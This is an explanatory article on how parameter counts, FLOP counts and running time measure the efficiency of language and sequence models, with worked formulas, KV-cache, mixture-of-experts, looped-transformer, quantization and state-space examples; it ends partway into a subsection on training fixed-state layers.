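# Parameter count, FLOPs and running time: measuring and comparing the efficiency of sequence models

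## What parameters, operations and running time each measure

*Nemotron-Flash* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports how long language models took to generate about 8,000 tokens, or pieces of text, on one NVIDIA H100 chip. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training), took 27.55 seconds. Llama-3.2-1B has twice as many parameters but took 21.44 seconds.

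Sequence models are neural networks that process text or other ordered data. Engineers describe their efficiency in three main ways. The parameter count is the number of trained values in the model. The FLOP count is the number of floating-point operations in a piece of work, such as processing one token or completing a whole training run. Running time is how long that work takes by the clock. Papers usually report one of the two counts, and readers often treat it as a proxy for running time.

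### Inside a language model

A token is usually a word or a fragment of one. A tokenizer, a separate program, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary produces fewer tokens for the same sentence. Huang, Fedorov and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-Flash*, gave their phone models a vocabulary of 202,000 entries partly for this reason. Comparing two models by FLOPs or running time per token is therefore fair only if they split text the same way. Researchers who build models that read single bytes often count FLOPs per byte instead.

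The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a large table of parameters. This list, or vector, then passes through a stack of layers in order, since each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. A layer consists mostly of weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of parameters, and most of its arithmetic is multiplying vectors by those matrices. After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and these scores are used to choose the next token.

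In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two blocks. The attention block carries information from one token to another. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The block compares each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then adds up their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query more closely. A fourth matrix maps the sum back into the form that the next block takes as input. The feed-forward block processes each token separately, multiplying its vector by two or three more matrices with a simple non-linear function in between.

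According to *SweetSpot* (2026), a study of the energy that language models use, the feed-forward blocks hold most of a large model's parameters, while the work of attention grows with the square of the input length. A longer text therefore increases the arithmetic per token but not the parameter count, because comparing queries with keys uses no parameters of its own.

### Training, prefill and decode

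Training adjusts the parameters that inference later uses. In a training step, as described in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022), the machine loads a batch of examples and runs a forward pass, which computes the model's output and keeps the intermediate results. A backward pass then goes through the same operations in reverse to find the gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would change the error. The optimiser uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Because the whole training text exists beforehand, the model can process all its tokens in parallel.

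Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes less arithmetic per token than training and does not require storing gradients or optimiser data. Unlike in training, however, the model cannot start on a new token until it has finished the previous one.

Inference has two phases. Prefill processes the prompt in parallel, much like the forward pass of training, and produces the first output token. Decode produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each with a pass through the entire model. Without a cache, every decode step would process the whole text again. The KV cache avoids this by storing the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which do not change once computed. Each step then computes the query, key and value of only the newest token and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

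The cache reduces arithmetic but uses memory. It grows with every token, and each request that a server handles needs its own. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that the cache for a single sequence of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 gigabytes in LLaMA 2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. In a conversation of several rounds, the server can keep the cache and run prefill only on the new tokens, which *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls "append prefill". The computation needed for a reply then depends on what the server has kept as well as on the length of the conversation.

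Prefill and decode can run at very different speeds for the same number of FLOPs, mainly because each time the chip fetches a weight matrix from memory, it uses the matrix for hundreds of tokens in prefill but only one token per request in decode. A reported inference speed is therefore incomplete without the phase in which it was measured.

### Mixture-of-experts and state-space models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with several blocks, called experts, and adds a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. The layer then adds up the chosen experts' outputs. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives two experts per token as typical, though the number varies between models. If a layer uses two of sixteen equal-sized experts per token, it stores eight times as many feed-forward parameters as it uses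 for that token. Such a model therefore has two parameter counts, the total and the number active for one token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, since the next token may go to any expert. The active count determines most of the arithmetic. When the experts are on several chips, the router must also send tokens between chips and back, and neither count includes that traffic.

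State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, change the attention block instead. They keep a fixed-size summary of the past, called the state. For each token, the model uses its weights to update the state, then computes an output from it. Storage per request and arithmetic per token therefore stay constant as the text grows, whereas a transformer has to read an ever larger cache. However, a fixed-size state cannot hold every detail of a long text. Fu and colleagues note that linear attention, a related group of designs with similarly compact memory, recalls earlier material less well than standard attention. For this reason, many recent models are hybrids, with a few attention layers among layers that use a fixed-size state. A per-token FLOP count for a transformer or a hybrid has to be reported with the text length, which hardly matters for a pure state-space model.

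### Storage, arithmetic and time

Parameter count is essentially a measure of storage. Multiplying it by the number of bytes per parameter gives the file size and the memory that the weights occupy. LLaMA 2-13B, at two bytes per parameter, takes 26 gigabytes. This memory requirement determines whether a model fits on a phone or a given chip, which is the first question for anyone deploying it.

FLOPs measure how much arithmetic a model does. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. For example, a University of Washington course page counts 20 FLOPs for the dot product of two lists of ten numbers, which takes ten multiplications and ten additions. A model's FLOP count is the sum over all its operations. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that FLOPs have no formal, universal definition, and people differ over which minor operations to include.

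Running time measures the delay or expense that a user experiences. Someone waiting for a reply cares about latency, the time one request or step takes. Huang and colleagues, who design assistants for phones, consider a four-second wait for the first token tolerable and a ten-second wait too long. A server operator cares more about throughput, the number of tokens per second across all requests. For training on rented chips, the bill is proportional to running time.

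*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do research on language models, treats parameters, operations and running time as separate goals. Its nine targets include total parameters, training FLOPs per token, training time, memory per active request and decode latency, each with its own practical reason. A system can do well on one target without improving the others, so the benchmark also limits resource use outside the chosen target.

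### FLOPs and FLOP/s

The final "s" in "FLOPs" is a plural. FLOPs are a quantity of work, like kilometres on a road. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a rate, like kilometres per hour, and it describes hardware. Divide the first by the second and the result is a time:

time ≥ FLOPs of the work ÷ peak FLOP/s of the chip

Google's TPU v5e chip, for instance, has a peak of 1.97 × 10^14 FLOP/s for numbers in a common 16-bit format. A job of 10^15 FLOPs in that format takes at least 5.1 seconds on this chip. The formula gives a lower limit because real programs seldom keep a chip at its peak.

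Writers confuse the number of operations with the number per second often enough that it is worth checking each time which one they mean. Huang and colleagues spell out "FLOPs" as operations per second in a sentence about how much computation models need, where they mean a count. EleutherAI's *transformer math*, a widely used guide to the resources needed for training, gives hardware throughput "in FLOPs", although throughput is a rate. Many people write "FLOPS" for the rate, but *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) uses that spelling for a count in a formula. The context nearly always makes the meaning clear, since a figure for a model, a token or a training run is a count, while a figure for a chip or a cluster is a rate.

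### The case for counting

Researchers like parameter counts and FLOPs because they can calculate both from the dimensions of the weight matrices and the length of the text, before writing any code. The results do not depend on hardware. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* reports FLOPs for this reason, to allow comparison across model sizes. Running times from different papers cannot be compared in this way, and Bartoldson and colleagues call such comparisons of training time "dubious at best".

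Parameter and FLOP counts can also predict running time, within limits. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports that generation speed on one Samsung phone is roughly inversely proportional to model size. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025), which studies models that sort search results, reports that latency rises with FLOPs and recommends using the count when nobody can yet measure on hardware. Neither is a demanding test, since much more work of the same kind would be expected to take longer. The models on the phone were all transformers, ranging from 140 million to several billion parameters, and the search paper compared each of two models with itself on lighter and heavier jobs. It is harder to predict how running times will compare between two unlike designs of similar size, which is where an author with a new architecture wants to rely on the count.

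Parameter count can understate or overstate how much arithmetic a model does. Chen and colleagues describe a design that stores one layer and applies it eight times in succession, so it has the parameters of one layer but does the arithmetic of eight. A mixture-of-experts model has many parameters but does modest arithmetic per token. A FLOP count accounts for both cases, but it doesn't show which operations must wait for others, how long the chip waits for data, or how much data chips must send to one another.

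### What running time mixes in

Running time reflects all of that, along with much that has nothing to do with the model's design, starting with the chip. Llama-3.2-1B was faster than Qwen3-0.6B on the H100, but when Huang and colleagues ran both on a Samsung phone, with their weights compressed to four bits, the smaller Qwen model decoded faster. Which of these models is faster therefore depends on the device and set-up.

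Running time depends just as much on software. Each operation on an accelerator (a chip built for this kind of arithmetic) runs through a small program called a kernel, and a good kernel may take an expert months to write. Experts have spent years improving the kernels for attention, while a new kind of layer may have only its inventors' first version, or none at all on some platforms. Huang and colleagues could not time Nemotron-Flash-1B on their phone because the standard software there did not support its custom operations. The introduction to the textbook *How to Scale Your Model* warns that promising architectures routinely fail because they cannot run efficiently at scale or because nobody puts in the work to make them do so. A model may therefore run slowly because of its design or only because less work has gone into its software. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues,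 2021) lists "even programming skill" among the things that distort comparisons of speed.

Running time also depends on batch size, the number of requests or examples that the machine processes together. A larger batch makes better use of the chip and raises throughput, but each step takes longer, so every user waits longer for the next token. A change in batch size may also help one model more than another.

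A company choosing a model for hardware it already owns should time the candidates under its own conditions, because the chip, kernels and batch size will affect the running time along with the model. *Bolmo* (2025), a project to build byte-level language models, also recommends measured inference time over FLOPs as the main guide to design choices. A researcher who claims that an architecture is more efficient in general needs both running times and counts such as FLOPs. A time from one machine with one set of kernels supports only a narrow claim. A count supports a broader claim, but about something that users do not directly pay for.

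The first step in comparing models is to count their parameters and operations, using the same rules for every model. The second is to time the models on stated hardware, measuring prefill, decode and training separately. The third is to decide whether to hold parameters, FLOPs or time equal, because that choice can change which model ranks first. The last steps are to test whether the claimed saving remains against a well-tuned baseline, and to report the counts, times and settings in enough detail for someone else to repeat the comparison.

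## Counting parameters, and what the count leaves out

A transformer's parameter count depends mostly on its width d (the length of the vector that represents each token), its number of layers and the size of its vocabulary. Developers of open models usually publish all three, so a reader can quickly check a stated size. The total normally includes the embeddings, although papers on scaling laws often leave them out.

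### From dimensions to a count

The attention block has four d × d weight matrices, which together hold 4d² parameters. In the original transformer, the feed-forward block uses one matrix to widen the vector from d numbers to 4d and another to narrow it back, adding 8d² parameters. A layer therefore has about 12d² parameters. The embedding table adds a row of d numbers for every vocabulary entry. The unembedding matrix has the same shape, and a model can use one matrix for both (tied embeddings) or store two (untied).

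parameters ≈ 12 × layers × d² + vocabulary × d, counting the last term twice if the embeddings are untied

Many current models have a gated feed-forward block, which has three matrices instead of two. The estimate still works if the designers make the block narrower to compensate. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained a model of width 2,048 whose feed-forward blocks widen the vector to 5,632, so each layer has 51.4 million parameters, against 50.3 million by the formula. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) has the same width but widens the vector to 8,192, so each layer has 67.1 million parameters, a third more than the formula gives. When the exact matrix shapes are available, adding up the parameters in each matrix is better than using the formula.

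In a small model the vocabulary can account for nearly everything. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a drafter, a helper model that proposes tokens for a larger model to check. It has four layers of width 256 and a vocabulary of about 262,000. By the formula its layers have 3.1 million parameters, while the embedding table has 67 million. The reported total is 76 million, so the table makes up almost 90% of the model. (The formula does not cover the parts that connect the drafter to the main model, which probably explains the rest.)

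A larger model from Marchenko and colleagues has 72 layers of width 2,048 and a vocabulary of 49,152. Its layers have 3.62 billion parameters, and its two untied tables have 0.20 billion, about 5% of the total. The total of 3.8 billion is close to the 3.9 billion they report. The tables' share falls as the width increases because a layer grows with the square of the width and a table only in proportion to it. Gemma 4 31B has the same large vocabulary as the drafter, but its embeddings are still just under 5% of its language model's parameters.

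Vocabulary can therefore change a model's apparent size without any change to its layers. When Marchenko and colleagues gave their 1.43-billion-parameter design a different tokenizer, the count rose to 1.86 billion. In another experiment they untied the embeddings of Qwen3-1.7B, which added 311 million parameters. Untying adds no arithmetic to a forward pass, because the model multiplies by an output matrix either way.

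Using the input table takes almost no arithmetic, since the model only looks up a row. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* tested fixed codes in place of the learned table, and one variant used about two thirds of the saved parameters for a 25th layer. That variant had 1.85% fewer parameters than the ordinary model but ran every token through an extra layer, so the paper calls this an approximate parameter match and "not a compute match". Comparisons with byte-level models have the same problem, because their embedding tables are very small.

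### Weights that the model uses repeatedly

A designer can also reduce the parameter count by running the same layer several times. The Universal Transformer (2018) applied one layer repeatedly, and ALBERT (2020) shared attention weights, feed-forward weights or both across its layers. Dehghani and colleagues found that the Universal Transformer looked efficient when they plotted quality against parameters, but much less efficient when they plotted it against FLOPs. Sharing weights does not save much memory in training either, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every repetition.

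Researchers now call such designs looped transformers. Marchenko and colleagues compared theirs, LoopLM, with two ordinary ("dense") models trained on the same data. LoopLM has 24 layers and runs each token through all of them three or four times. The team measured decode speed on one H100, with a single request at a time.

| Model | Stored parameters | Layers run per token | Billion FLOPs per token | Weights in memory | Tokens per second |
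|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 24 layers | 1.4 billion | 24 | 2.67 | 2.67 GiB | 499 |
| LoopLM, three passes | 1.4 billion | 72 | 7.60 | 2.67 GiB | 173 |
| LoopLM, four passes | 1.4 billion | 96 | 10.07 | 2.67 GiB | 129 |
| Dense, 72 layers | 3.9 billion | 72 | 7.60 | 7.27 GiB | 174 |

LoopLM has about as many parameters as the small dense model, but with three passes its arithmetic and speed are close to those of the large one, which has 3.9 billion parameters. With four passes, LoopLM beat the small model on all twelve benchmarks but did almost four times as much arithmetic per token. At equal inference arithmetic, the large model matched or beat LoopLM on every benchmark, and it also took less compute to train.

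The looped model does save memory for weights, but this saving matters less on a busy server. Each pass needs its own keys and values, so at three passes the KV cache is as large as that of the 72-layer dense model. For one request with 4,096 tokens of text, weights and cache together take 4.9 GiB in LoopLM and 9.5 GiB in the 72-layer model. For 32 such requests, they take 74.7 and 79.3 GiB.

Looping can also reduce the parameter count without much change in the arithmetic. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) kept constant the number of layers each token passes through, but repeated some layers two, four or eight times instead of storing distinct ones. The looped models did nearly the same arithmetic per token as the ordinary model, with about 61%, 41% and 31% of its parameters, respectively.

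In one result, parameter count predicts running time better than FLOPs do. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), cites timings of MobileLLM on an iPhone 13. The 30-layer version took 15.6 milliseconds, and a version that ran every layer twice took 16.0. A model with 60 distinct layers took 29.0 milliseconds, although it does about as much arithmetic as the looped one. The order of the repetitions probably explains the difference from LoopLM. The looped MobileLLM repeats each layer immediately, while that layer's weights are still in the chip's fast memory. LoopLM runs all 24 layers before it returns to the first, and by then the chip has to fetch the weights again.

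### Total and active parameters

Mixture-of-experts models have far more parameters than they use for any one token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*, an open model released in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion (less than 5%) are active for a given token.

Even the active count depends on what people include. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model locally, gives 52 billion because it counts the embeddings and output layers. A 6% difference rarely matters by itself, but it could in a close comparison between two models whose developers count differently.

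Neither a model's total parameter count nor its active count determines the other. Google DeepMind lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters with 49 billion active, so it matches Mistral Large 4 on one measure and is 50% larger on the other.

The active count can roughly predict how long a single request takes. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, timed two Gemma 4 models that each use roughly 4 billion parameters per token. The mixture-of-experts model, which has 26 billion parameters in total, had a median latency of 2.8 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the smaller E4B. They sent requests one after another. The latencies may not stay this close when a server handles many requests at once, because different requests may use different experts.

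### Parameters in lookup tables

A table such as the input embedding can add many parameters but almost no arithmetic. Some recent designs exploit this by giving individual layers their own tables. Gemma 4 E2B, a model for phones, has 1.87 billion parameters in its layers' weight matrices and 0.40 billion in its ordinary embedding. Another 2.34 billion are in per-layer embeddings, one table for each of its 35 layers. Divided by the number of layers and the vocabulary size, that is about 256 numbers per token in each table, so the model reads about 9,000 of the 2.34 billion numbers for each token.

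The algebra in *STAPLE* (2026), which adds such tables to a model that someone has already trained, makes the separation explicit. In its compact version, each table holds r numbers for every entry in a vocabulary of size V, and a small matrix converts them to the feed-forward block's inner width, f. The cost per layer is:

added parameters = V × r + f × r

added FLOPs per token = 2 × f × r

The vocabulary size, V, appears only in the first line, so doubling it nearly doubles the added parameters but leaves the added arithmetic unchanged. With the paper's settings, r = 512 and f = 8,192, the extra work is 8.4 million FLOPs per token in each layer, under 1% of the total for a model with a billion parameters. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) examines another variant, in which a lookup replaces the output of one of the feed-forward matrices. The layer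 then does less arithmetic, although the model stores more parameters.

These parameters improve the model slightly. OLMo-2 1B averaged 45.59 on benchmarks with STAPLE's full-size tables in twelve layers, compared with 44.39 after ordinary further training. With a vocabulary of 100,000, tables of that size would hold almost 10 billion parameters. Adding 10 billion parameters to the layers themselves should produce a larger gain, so it makes little sense to treat the two kinds of parameter as equivalent units of model capacity.

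### The same count in different formats

Parameters are numbers, and engineers can store a number with more or fewer bits. Quantization, which means storing weights at lower precision, reduces the size of the file without changing the count. Google publishes these approximate memory requirements for Gemma 4, including a 20% allowance for loading:

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
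| E2B | 11.4 GB | 5.7 GB | 2.9 GB |
| 12B | 26.7 GB | 13.4 GB | 6.7 GB |
| 26B-A4B (mixture of experts) | 57.7 GB | 28.8 GB | 14.4 GB |
| 31B | 69.9 GB | 34.9 GB | 17.5 GB |

The 31-billion-parameter model needs less memory at 4 bits than the 12-billion-parameter model does at 16 bits. If memory matters, a claim that one model is smaller than another is therefore incomplete without the number format.

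Dividing by four slightly underestimates the size of a 4-bit model. The technical report gives 19.2 GB for the 4-bit version of the 31B model, more than the 17.5 GB in Google's planning table, which is supposed to include an allowance. Formats of this type also need space to store a scaling factor for each small block of weights. The stated bit width can be even less accurate at very low precision. Unsloth's "1-bit" version of Mistral Large 4 occupies 223 GB, or 1.7 bits per parameter.

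The number format often determines what hardware a buyer needs. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* offers an earlier 675-billion-parameter model in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. The 8-bit weights alone take about 675 GB, more than the 640 GB on a server with eight 80 GB H100 chips. Mistral AI therefore recommends newer chips with more memory for the 8-bit version and H100s for the 4-bit one.

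Training needs far more memory per parameter than inference. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), a common training set-up takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the optimiser keeps a high-precision copy of the weight and two running averages. At inference, a 16-bit weight takes two bytes.

### Sizes in model names

The "E" in Gemma 4 E2B stands for "effective". The model has about 5 billion parameters in total, but only 2.3 billion effective parameters, a count that leaves out the per-layer tables. The effective count describes the model's arithmetic reasonably well, but it has already misled people about the model's size. *AssameseLM-E2B* (2026), which adapts the model to Assamese, presents it as a 2-billion-parameter model. Garg and Sagtani list the total parameters of E2B as about 2 billion and those of E4B as about 4 billion, roughly half the true figure in each case.

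Google's documents are also inconsistent. The technical report gives E2B a text-only memory footprint of 4.6 GB at 16 bits, which is what 2.3 billion parameters would occupy, while the planning table gives 11.4 GB. The lower figure seems to leave out the per-layer tables. It may be fair for a phone that keeps those tables in slower storage and fetches a few rows at a time, but someone loading the whole model onto a graphics card needs the higher figure. The report also describes E2B as roughly matching the older Gemma 3 27B with a tenth as many parameters, but the fraction is closer to a fifth if you count all the parameters E2B stores.

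*Parcae* (2026) uses "effective" in almost the opposite sense. It counts a layer's parameters once for each time the layer runs, so a looped model's effective count is larger than its stored count, whereas Gemma's is smaller. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a clearer convention, giving one number for the distinct parameters stored and another for those used in a forward pass, with a repeated layer counted each time it runs. By that convention OrbitLM-1.8B, a larger LoopLM, stores 1.86 billion parameters and applies 5.24 billion per token.

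### Where the count is reliable

Dehghani and colleagues call parameter count the most problematic of the common efficiency measures when people use it alone. It is still the right starting point for estimating memory, because the total count and the number format determine the minimum memory a machine needs to hold all the weights.

Parameter count also works well within a family of models that share a design. The two dense models in the LoopLM comparison have the same width and kind of layer and differ only in depth. The larger has 2.7 times the parameters, does 2.8 times the arithmetic and takes 2.9 times as long per token. The relationship weakens when models differ in width as well as depth. Dehghani and colleagues compared a deep and a wide image model with similar parameter counts and FLOPs. The deep one was clearly the better choice by either count but not by speed, because a chip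 has to run layers in order but can do the work inside a wide layer in parallel.

Even within a model family, training compute depends on the amount of text the model reads as well as its parameter count. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on the same compute budget as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher by giving it more than four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. It also needs much less compute to run because it has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, although that difference did not reduce the compute used to train it.

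## Counting the operations of a model

The usual estimate is that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs. The 6 comes from counting the matrix multiplications that involve each weight. The same count also shows which parameters to include in N and what to add for long texts or unusual layers.

### From one matrix product to 6ND

Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix produces m × n numbers. Each one is the dot product of two lists of k numbers, which takes k multiplications and k − 1 additions. Engineers round this up to k multiply-accumulates (one multiplication plus one addition each), or 2k FLOPs, so:

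FLOPs of a matrix product = 2 × m × k × n

PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to write their models, has an operation counter that uses this rule. According to a comment in its source code, Debian's *flop_counter.py*, 2k − 1 would be technically correct. For k = 4,096, rounding up to 2k adds about 0.01%.

Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes 2mkn FLOPs. In a language model, m is the number of tokens and the k × n matrix holds the weights, so each of its kn parameters accounts for two FLOPs per token. If the weight matrices have N parameters in total, a forward pass through them takes 2N FLOPs per token.

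The backward pass computes two products for every weight matrix. One multiplies the gradients of the layer's output by the weights to give the gradients passed to the previous layer. The other multiplies the output gradients by the layer's stored inputs to give the gradients used to adjust the weights. Hu (2026) writes out the forward product and both backward products in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, a study of training with four-bit numbers. All three combine the same three dimensions in different orders, so each takes 2mkn FLOPs. The backward pass therefore takes 4N FLOPs per token, twice as many as the forward pass, and training takes 6N FLOPs per token.

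### Which parameters belong in N

N should include every parameter that multiplies a token's vector, once for each time it does so. This excludes lookup tables such as the input embedding but includes the unembedding matrix, even if the model uses the same matrix for both. The parameters of a looped layer count once per pass.

The 6ND rule leaves out several kinds of work. The largest is comparing queries with keys in attention, which uses no parameters. The rule also leaves out simple operations such as normalisation, and the optimiser's arithmetic. The optimiser adds few FLOPs per token because it runs once per update, and each update in Hu's training runs covers 4.2 million tokens. Even at 20 operations per parameter, it would add only about 38,000 FLOPs per token to a total of 58 billion.

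Many training programs also discard intermediate results to save memory, then repeat parts of the forward pass to get them back. The rule doesn't count this repeated work, so it estimates the arithmetic the model requires rather than the total the chip performs.

### The attention term

Attention splits each query, key and value into several shorter vectors, called heads, and processes each head separately. For one token and one head, taking the dot product of the query with S keys, each of which has d_h numbers, takes 2 × d_h × S FLOPs. Adding up the S values, each multiplied by its weight, takes as many again, so the forward pass takes 4 × d_h × S FLOPs. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), which presents an attention kernel for models of single-cell data, gives the same count for a whole batch. The text length is squared in that version because the model repeats the comparisons for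 every token in the text.

In the backward pass, each of these two products again gives rise to two others, so training takes 12 × d_h × S per token and head. For a model with L layers and H heads per layer:

training FLOPs per token ≈ 6 × (N − N_emb) + 12 × L × H × d_h × S

Here N is the total parameter count and N_emb is the size of the input embedding table. Hu takes this formula from TorchTitan, a PyTorch library for training.

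H is the number of query heads. In many models, several query heads share the same keys and values, which shrinks the KV cache and the key and value weight matrices. This sharing does not reduce the attention term, because attention scores are still computed separately for each query head.

The formula also assumes that every token attends to all S tokens, but on average only about half of them come before it, so some papers halve the term. The chip may also perform more operations than the formula gives. *Better Models, Faster Training* puts the backward pass of attention at 2.5 times the forward pass, because the kernel recalculates the query–key scores instead of storing them.

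### An 8-billion-parameter example

Hu's main model is of the Llama 3 type. It has 8,030,261,248 parameters, of which 525,336,576 are in the input embedding. It has 32 layers of width 4,096, and each layer has 32 query heads of size 128. The training texts are 8,192 tokens long. The formula gives:

6 × 7,504,924,672 + 12 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 8,192 = 57,914,449,920 FLOPs per token

The published dimensions are enough to divide this among the parts of the model. All the figures below are in billions and rounded.

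| Part of the model | Parameters | FLOPs per token, S = 8,192 | FLOPs per token, S = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight matrices | 1.34 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| Feed-forward weight matrices | 5.64 | 11.27 | 11.27 |
| Unembedding | 0.53 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Comparing queries with keys and adding values | 0 | 4.29 | 68.72 |
| Forward pass | 8.03 | 19.3 | 83.7 |
| Training (three times the forward pass) | | 57.9 | 251.2 |

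At 8,192 tokens, the attention term makes up 22% of the arithmetic. At 131,072 tokens, it makes up 82%, and the total arithmetic per token is more than four times as large. The two terms are equal at about 28,600 tokens. If the attention term were halved, its share would be 13% at 8,192 tokens and 70% at 131,072.

Multiplying the total parameter count by six gives an estimate of 48.2 billion FLOPs per token at either length. At 8,192 tokens this is 17% too low. The estimate includes 3.2 billion FLOPs for the input embedding, which needs none, and leaves out 12.9 billion for attention, so the errors partly cancel. At 131,072 tokens the estimate is less than a fifth of the correct figure.

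### Counting the small operations too

A comparison between architectures may need a more careful count. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, which keeps a fixed-size state instead of a KV cache. The 6ND rule gives the same operation count for a transformer and an xLSTM with the same N and D, whatever the text length, so it does not reflect the main difference between them.

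Beck and colleagues instead list every operation in each kind of layer and give its FLOP count as a function of the model's dimensions. They separate the work that is the same for every token from the work that depends on text length. They count three FLOPs per number for normalisation, five per score for the softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights) and one for most other simple operations, such as an exponential. They also state the choices that affect the total, including halving the attention term.

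With the FLOP values assigned to them, these small operations add about 23 million FLOPs, or 0.13%, to the 17 billion in a forward pass of the 8-billion-parameter model at 8,192 tokens. Nearly all of the added FLOPs come from the softmax. Counting an exponential as one FLOP or ten therefore hardly changes the total.

Operations that add few FLOPs can still take a noticeable amount of time, because the parts of a chip that multiply matrices quickly cannot perform them. *Tiled Flash Linear Attention* (2025) presents faster kernels for xLSTM and compares two versions of its layer. The more complex version needs at most about 2% more FLOPs at the head sizes tested, but the simpler version runs its forward pass 30% faster. The paper attributes most of this speedup to merging two loops in the kernel into one, which the simpler version allows, rather than to the missing operations themselves.

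A full list also makes mistakes easier to find, since each weight matrix should contribute two FLOPs per parameter. In their tables, Beck and colleagues count only one for the xLSTM layer's input and forget gates. For a model of width 4,096 with eight heads, this omits about 66,000 FLOPs per layer, far too few to affect their results.

The same method works for inference, which needs only the forward pass. A token that the model generates after t earlier ones costs:

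decode FLOPs ≈ 2 × (N − N_emb) + 4 × L × H × d_h × t

When the 8-billion-parameter model reads a prompt of 8,192 tokens and writes a reply of 1,000, prefill takes about 141 trillion FLOPs and decode about 20 trillion. The attention term should be halved only for prefill, because during decode the newest token attends to every earlier one. The generation formula in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* also includes the halving factor, so anyone who reuses it should set that factor to 1.

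### Mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the formula becomes the number of active parameters, again without the input embedding. With E experts and a model of width d, the router adds a small matrix product that takes 2 × d × E FLOPs per token per layer in the forward pass. Weighting and summing the outputs of the k chosen experts takes about 2 × k × d more.

For example, if each feed-forward block in the 8-billion-parameter model is replaced with 16 experts of the same size, and each token uses two of them, the model has 93 billion parameters, but only 13.1 billion are used in multiplications for a given token. In each layer, the two experts take 705 million FLOPs per token, the router 131,000 and the final addition 16,000. Leaving out the router barely changes the count, but using the total parameter count would overstate the arithmetic in the weight matrices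 sevenfold.

This count assumes that each expert processes exactly the tokens the router assigns to it. Some programs give every expert a batch of fixed size. They pad batches that are not full, which adds operations, and drop tokens that do not fit, which removes operations.

### Sliding-window attention

In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the most recent W tokens, so W replaces S in the attention term when the text is longer than the window. If every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model had a window of 4,096 tokens, the attention term at 131,072 tokens would fall from 206 billion FLOPs per token to 6.4 billion.

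Designers usually combine windowed layers with some full-attention layers, so the attention term is a sum over layers. With 24 windowed layers and eight full ones, it comes to 56 billion FLOPs per token, 91% of which comes from the full layers. Replacing one of these with a windowed layer would save about 6 billion FLOPs per token, while shortening the window would save very little.

These figures overstate the saving. The formula counts twice the necessary work for full attention, where a token has on average only S/2 tokens before it, but it is almost exact for a short window, where nearly every token has W tokens before it. Here the formula gives a 32-fold reduction in each windowed layer, while the number of query–key pairs needed falls only about 16-fold. A fair comparison should count only the pairs that each layer needs.

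### Layers with a fixed-size state

State-space and linear-attention layers have no term that grows with the text. Each head stores its state as a grid of d_v × d_k numbers, where d_v is the length of a value and d_k the length of a key. Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026), in *ReplaySSM*, count what one head of Mamba-2 does for each new token in decode:

- It multiplies the old state by a decay factor, which takes d_v × d_k FLOPs.
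- It multiplies the new value by the new key to form a grid of the same size, which takes another d_v × d_k.
- It adds this grid to the state, for d_v × d_k more.
- It multiplies the state by the query to produce the output, which takes 2 × d_v × d_k − d_v.

The total is 5 × d_v × d_k − d_v operations. The multiplier depends on the update rule. Basic linear attention has no decay, so it needs about 4 × d_v × d_k. Gated DeltaNet, a design used in some recent Qwen models, has to read from the state before updating it, so it needs about 7 × d_v × d_k.

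State updates are a small part of the arithmetic in a large model. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, a hybrid with about 12 billion active parameters, has 40 Mamba-2 layers with 128 heads each, where d_v is 64 and d_k is 128. Its state updates take a total of 0.21 billion FLOPs per token, compared with about 24 billion for the weights. Liou and colleagues found that the updates take a much larger share of the running time than of the FLOPs.

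#### Why training uses a different count

If training also processed the text one token after another, each update would have to wait for the previous one and most of the chip would sit idle. Programs therefore use a parallel form of the same calculation. In the fully parallel version, the layer compares every token with every earlier one, much as attention does, instead of building the state, so the work per token grows with the length of the text.

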